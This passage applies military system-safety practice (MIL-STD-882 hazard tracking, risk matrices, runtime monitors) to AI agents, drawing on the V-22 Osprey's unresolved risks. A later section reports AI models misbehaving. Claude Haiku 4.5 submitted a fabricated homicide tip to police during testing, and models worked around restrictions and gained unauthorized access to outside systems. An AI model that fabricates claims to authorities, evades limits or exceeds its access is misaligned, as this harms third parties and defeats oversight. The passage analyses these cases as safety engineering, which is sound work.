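- **Tasks 13 and 14** record the hazards of the subsystem and review how the team developed the algorithm.

A team that wants the highest of five confidence levels does all fourteen. At the lowest level it does only the first four.

The questions about justification suit the database agent well, because the company might find that a fixed script could remove old records just as easily. If nobody can supervise a function, Nagy also wants the developer to document its weaknesses, such as its expected success rate. The data tasks are much harder to apply, because they assume a model that sorts inputs into known classes and a team that can inspect the training data. A company that rents a language model usually can't inspect its training data. Nagy's slides report no results from using the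 tasks.

The Army's Aviation and Missile Command is revising its software safety rules for AI. Mutuel, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, lists severity, software control and level of rigor among the criteria that need adapting, but doesn't give the new criteria. The command's safety office wants to assess the equipment and its use in operations together, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It expects to review only AI whose decisions people can override. Mutuel also lists AI among the subjects for revision F of MIL-STD-882.

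In the one result it reports, the office applied STPA to a planned family of Army aircraft and the systems around them, found missing interfaces and produced new test cases. That is useful, but Mutuel doesn't say how many interfaces were missing or whether a PHA would have found them. She calls this kind of analysis "an avenue but not a complete solution".

Newer guidance concentrates on testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It recommends that test teams measure a model's worst behaviour as well as its average, and how much small changes in the input alter the output. It also calls for new measures of reliability, because the average time between failures is of little use for software.

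The guidebook discusses runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the model and switches to a simpler, more dependable system when the model's output appears unreliable. For the database agent, the monitor could send an unusual request to a fixed script. Testers must check that the monitor detects problems and switches in time, and that the simpler system can do the job. Runtime assurance fits the standard's control categories because a working monitor is an independent safeguard. The guidebook offers advice rather than trial results, and it leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of safety engineering to later editions.

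The Department's AI office has changed the definitions instead. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the standard's list of losses with any "harm", including harm to society or to a mission, and drops the word "unintentional" from the definition of a mishap. This brings in many AI hazards that revision E excludes, but its severity table has no place for some of them, such as harm to society. The framework requires a risk assessment and lets the developer choose the method.

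### Objections to the risk matrix

Risk matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). The standard's own matrix rates a $1 million loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 as 2C, or Serious, and that risk costs $1,000 a year on average. It rates a $900,000 loss with a yearly chance of 9 in 1,000 as 3C, or only Medium, even though that risk costs $8,100 a year on average. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than random ranking when severe risks are rare and mild ones are common, which is the usual pattern in safety.

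Defenders of the matrix can fairly reply that it is meant for deciding who must approve a risk, and that a rough sorting is enough for this. But managers also use risk levels to decide what to fix first, and for that they should keep the estimated probability and cost next to each risk assessment code.

Those estimates may be guesses. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, raised this objection in 2019 in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*. For example, to be 95% confident of the database agent's figure of 1 in a billion from experience alone, the company would need about three billion tasks without a loss, which would take 15,000 years.

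The company could test the block separately. If the agent attempts a disastrous deletion once in 100,000 tasks, the block must fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, and about 30,000 tests without a failure would support that. But the tests must resemble what the agent does in use. If they include only large single deletions, they will miss a series of small ones, and the true risk could be thousands of times higher than the estimate.

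Analysts may also rate the same hazard differently. Khlaaf and her colleagues rated biased code from Codex as Critical and Probable, which is High in the standard's matrix. In her later paper, Khlaaf uses a similar hazard from that analysis as an illustration and rates it Critical and Occasional, which is Serious. Part of the difference may come from the probability bands, because her Occasional band runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, which includes all of Appendix A's Probable band. Agreeing on the bands beforehand would remove that source of disagreement, but analysts could still disagree about the evidence.

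For the most dangerous AI systems, the worst problem is that the top severity category, which starts at one death or $10 million, has no upper limit. An accident that kills one technician and a pandemic that kills a million people are both Catastrophic. If each has a 1 in 2 million chance of happening, both are rated 1E, or Medium, even though the expected number of deaths is a million times higher for the pandemic.

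Revision E lets programmes tailor the tables with formal approval, and a company that uses the standard voluntarily can add severity categories for thousands or millions of deaths. It would also have to split the Improbable level, which has no lower limit. Otherwise, a 1 in 2 million chance of a pandemic would get the same rating as a 1 in a trillion chance.

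## Tracking each hazard until it is eliminated or accepted

The hazard tracking system (HTS) exists to make sure somebody acts on the ratings and proposals from a preliminary hazard analysis (PHA). Revision E calls the system "closed-loop" but doesn't define the term. In practice, an entry stays open until the programme has eliminated the hazard, or has reduced the risk, checked the reduction and obtained a signed acceptance. New information can reopen it.

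### The record for one hazard

The table below groups the Task 106 fields by purpose and fills them in for the database agent. Suppose the company has built the automatic block on bulk deletions but not the snapshots, and wants to run a trial of 2,000 tasks in the meantime.

| Purpose | Task 106 fields | Entry for the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the hazard is | Hazard, causal factor, effects, mishap | The agent can delete or overwrite live customer records. It may mistake the live database for a test copy. Staff could not serve customers. The mishap is permanent loss of the records. |
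| Where it applies | System, subsystem, mode, hardware or software version, related requirements | Coding agent, release 1.2, with the language model of 1 May. Normal operation. No single command may delete more than 100 records. |
| How large the risk is | Initial, target and event risk assessment codes | Initial: 2A, High (one year, no safeguards). Target: 3D, Medium (one year, block and snapshots). Event: 2D, Medium (trial, block only). |
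| What the company does about it | Mitigations identified and selected, verification and validation method | Identified: read-only copy, snapshots, block, alert. Selected: block and snapshots. Checks: 30,000 attempted deletions against the block, and a practice restoration from a snapshot. |
| Who acts, and how far they have got | Action person and organisation, hazard status | Head of database engineering. Open, because the snapshots are unfinished. |
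| Who accepted the risk | Titles and organisations of those who accepted and concurred, date, location of the signed document | Chief technology officer, with the head of customer service concurring. 12 May, for the trial only. Company safety archive. |
| What has changed | Log of the first entry and every later change | 2 March: entry opened. 20 April: block passed its tests. 12 May: trial approved. |

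The version field is especially useful for AI. If the language model's developer releases an update, the company can look up which tests and acceptances relied on the old version.

But Task 106 has no field for a deadline. William Thacker, who wrote the NDIA comparison of the required fields, includes an estimated completion date and a rating of the current risk in his list for a more advanced system. The company should add both. Otherwise the snapshots could stay unfinished for years while the record met every requirement of the task.

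### Accepting a risk

The authority must accept a risk before anyone or anything is exposed to the hazard. If the risk is Serious or High, a user representative of equivalent rank must also concur. In a test, this representative comes from the organisation responsible for the people and things the test puts at risk. The government then keeps the system configuration and the supporting documents for the life of the system.

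In the trial of the database agent, the chance of losing the records is about 2 in a million, so the risk is coded 2D, which is Medium. The chief technology officer alone could accept that risk. But without snapshots, the agent's software criticality index is 2, so if the company can't complete the design analysis for a language model, it has to record a Serious risk. The head of customer service must then agree before the trial starts, and could refuse and insist on snapshots, which would make the analysis unnecessary.

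Revision E sets no upper limit on the risk that an authority may accept. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation, so a program can proceed even with a High risk. The signature at least makes an identifiable official responsible for accepting the risk.

Accident reports, user feedback or a change to the system can reopen an entry. Suppose the agent enters full service with both safeguards, and a model update then makes it attempt disastrous deletions ten times as often. The yearly chance of a loss rises from 0.0002 to 0.002, and the code changes from 3D to 3C. The risk level is still Medium, but the authority has to accept the revised risk. For this to happen, the people who install the update have to tell the people who maintain the record, and revision E requires procedures for telling them.

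### The V-22 Osprey

The military's V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Four accidents since 2022 have killed 20 service members. The Osprey's programme office had recorded many of the dangers years earlier.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the office had closed 45 of its risk assessments but had not fully resolved another 34 (*Osprey Aircraft*, 2025). An assessment was closed once the office had completed its mitigations and accepted the remaining risk. Six of the 34 were general risks of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the programme had accepted for the life of the aircraft. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years. GAO's later testimony to Congress, also titled *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), adds that 19 of the 34 were still open,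 meaning that the office had identified the risk but had not yet analysed or responded to it.

In December 2025, the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) published its own review of 12 accidents of the most serious class over four years. Seven of them involved failed parts. According to Defense One (2025), the review found that the programme had entered these risks in its database but had not dealt with them in time, with catastrophic outcomes in five of the 12 accidents.

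The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports the review's figures for risks that the Navy rated Catastrophic but Remote, or 1D in revision E's notation. The Osprey had 12 unresolved risks with this rating. Six of them had already occurred, in 74 in-flight events, and three of those events were catastrophic.

A failure that is Remote for one flight hour can still happen several times across a fleet, so these events don't prove that the ratings were wrong. But the programme left some of these risks in place for more than a decade.

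One was a clutch fault that the programme first observed in 2010. It redesigned the clutch and changed the pilots' instructions, but it did not fully understand the fault and had no effective protection against the worst outcome until 2023. The fault caused a fatal crash in June 2022.

Another risk was impurities in the gears' steel. The Air Current reports that NAVAIR had known of this risk for over a decade without telling operators. In November 2023 a gearbox failure, probably caused by such an impurity, killed eight people. A purer alloy should cut these failures by 85%, but the risk code will stay at 1D.

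Officials gave GAO several reasons for the delays, including unclear priorities, difficult engineering, shifting funds and the lack of a continuous process for reviewing plans and milestones. Some hazards never entered the hazard-tracking process. Osprey units named maintenance workloads and inexperienced crews among their top safety issues, but the programme office ruled these out of scope because the individual services manage personnel and training.

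Since 2024 the office has drawn up action plans with owners, completion dates and funding sources. The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) gives target dates of 2033 for completing the gearbox fixes and 2034 for redesigning a part that connects the gearbox to the engine. All five of GAO's recommendations were still open in July 2026. NAVAIR (2025) maintains that the Osprey is airworthy under the controls now in place.

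The Osprey is an extreme case. It is the only military aircraft of its kind, three services share it, and GAO examined it because of its accidents. We can't use this one programme to estimate how often hazard tracking fails, or how many accidents the 45 closed assessments prevented. It does show that a programme can keep a detailed record of a hazard for years without fixing it. The problem is milder on the Navy's other aircraft, where catastrophic risks have gone unresolved for an average of six years, compared with more than ten on the Osprey, according to Newsday.

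### What AI developers publish

Leading AI companies publish several kinds of document that overlap with a hazard record. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

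A system card describes a model and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, for example, covers the model's safety when it acts as an agent, its alignment, and its tendency to cheat on tasks to earn high scores. A risk report makes an argument about a particular danger. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its models at the time posed no significant risk of sabotage that would contribute to a catastrophe. The argument did not cover harm that people cause deliberately.

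These documents often contain more evidence than an HTS entry would. But they follow models rather than hazards, so a reader who wants to know what has happened to one hazard over two years has to piece the answer together from many documents. They also tend to lack four things that Task 106 requires:

- **Version:** they name the model, but usually not the release of the prompts, tools and safeguards around it.
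- **Owner:** they seldom identify who has to fix a given hazard.
- **Target risk:** they may set limits for a whole class of danger, but not a planned level for each hazard.
- **Acceptance:** the company decides for itself that the risk is low enough, without formal agreement from anyone outside who bears it.

Companies may keep some of this information internally, where outsiders can't check it.

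### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting round restrictions on data, and evading the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

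In the case that drew the most attention, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts.

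The tip went to spam and no investigator received it. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it, so most of the delay came from poor monitoring.

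Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". In a tracking system, the three parts of the case could look like this:

| Event | Entry |
|---|---|
| False tip | New hazard: a model under test can submit forms to real organisations. Causal factor: its instructions don't forbid this. Version: Claude Haiku 4.5. Mode: internal evaluation. |
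| Delay | Failed check on an existing mitigation: monitoring missed the tip for 72 days. New requirement: a maximum time for detecting such actions and telling those affected. |
| Suspension of internet access | Selected mitigation, in force for all internal evaluations. Before anyone restores access: tests of the monitoring and a new risk acceptance. |

An analyst could probably have listed this hazard before the test, since forms are common on the web and the model was visiting pages at random. The suspension is a strong mitigation because it removes the hazard from internal evaluations while it lasts. It doesn't cover customers whose agents use the live internet, so customer use needs its own entry. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove the hazard.

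Anthropic fairly describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal, but a severity rating concerns what could happen. If the tip had reached a detective, it might have diverted a murder investigation or put an innocent person under suspicion. Revision E has no category for those harms unless they lead to injury or financial loss.

An HTS would not have found the tip on its own, because it only records events that someone has already detected. Anthropic had a similar problem with more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026. The company discovered the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, so the prospect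 of outside scrutiny helped complete the record. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe.

### Who may accept the risk

Under the standard, the contractor who builds a system cannot accept its risks on the government's behalf. An AI developer usually builds the model, rates its risks and decides whether to go ahead. The Philadelphia test exposed the police and the public to risk, and neither knew about the test.

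If Anthropic had followed revision E and rated the risk Serious or High, the police department would have been the natural choice for user representative. For a Low or Medium risk, the standard would not have required anyone's concurrence. A company can't ask the owner of every website for permission, which is a good reason to run such tests on copies of websites.

Government acceptance of risk also has limits. Decisions about the Osprey's risks stayed within the military, which needed the aircraft to fly, and official oversight did not get the risks fixed quickly. An outside authority is more useful if it can also set deadlines and stop work when the developer misses them.

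State laws add outside reporting and audits, but they don't create an equivalent of the risk acceptance authority. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law taking effect at the same time will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

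The false tip probably would not count as a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody. If it did count, and the reporting period began at discovery, the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police would meet California's deadline but miss New York's. Neither deadline would shorten the 72 days before discovery. Annual audits might shorten such delays if the auditors plant unauthorized actions in a company's test logs and measure how long its staff take to find them.
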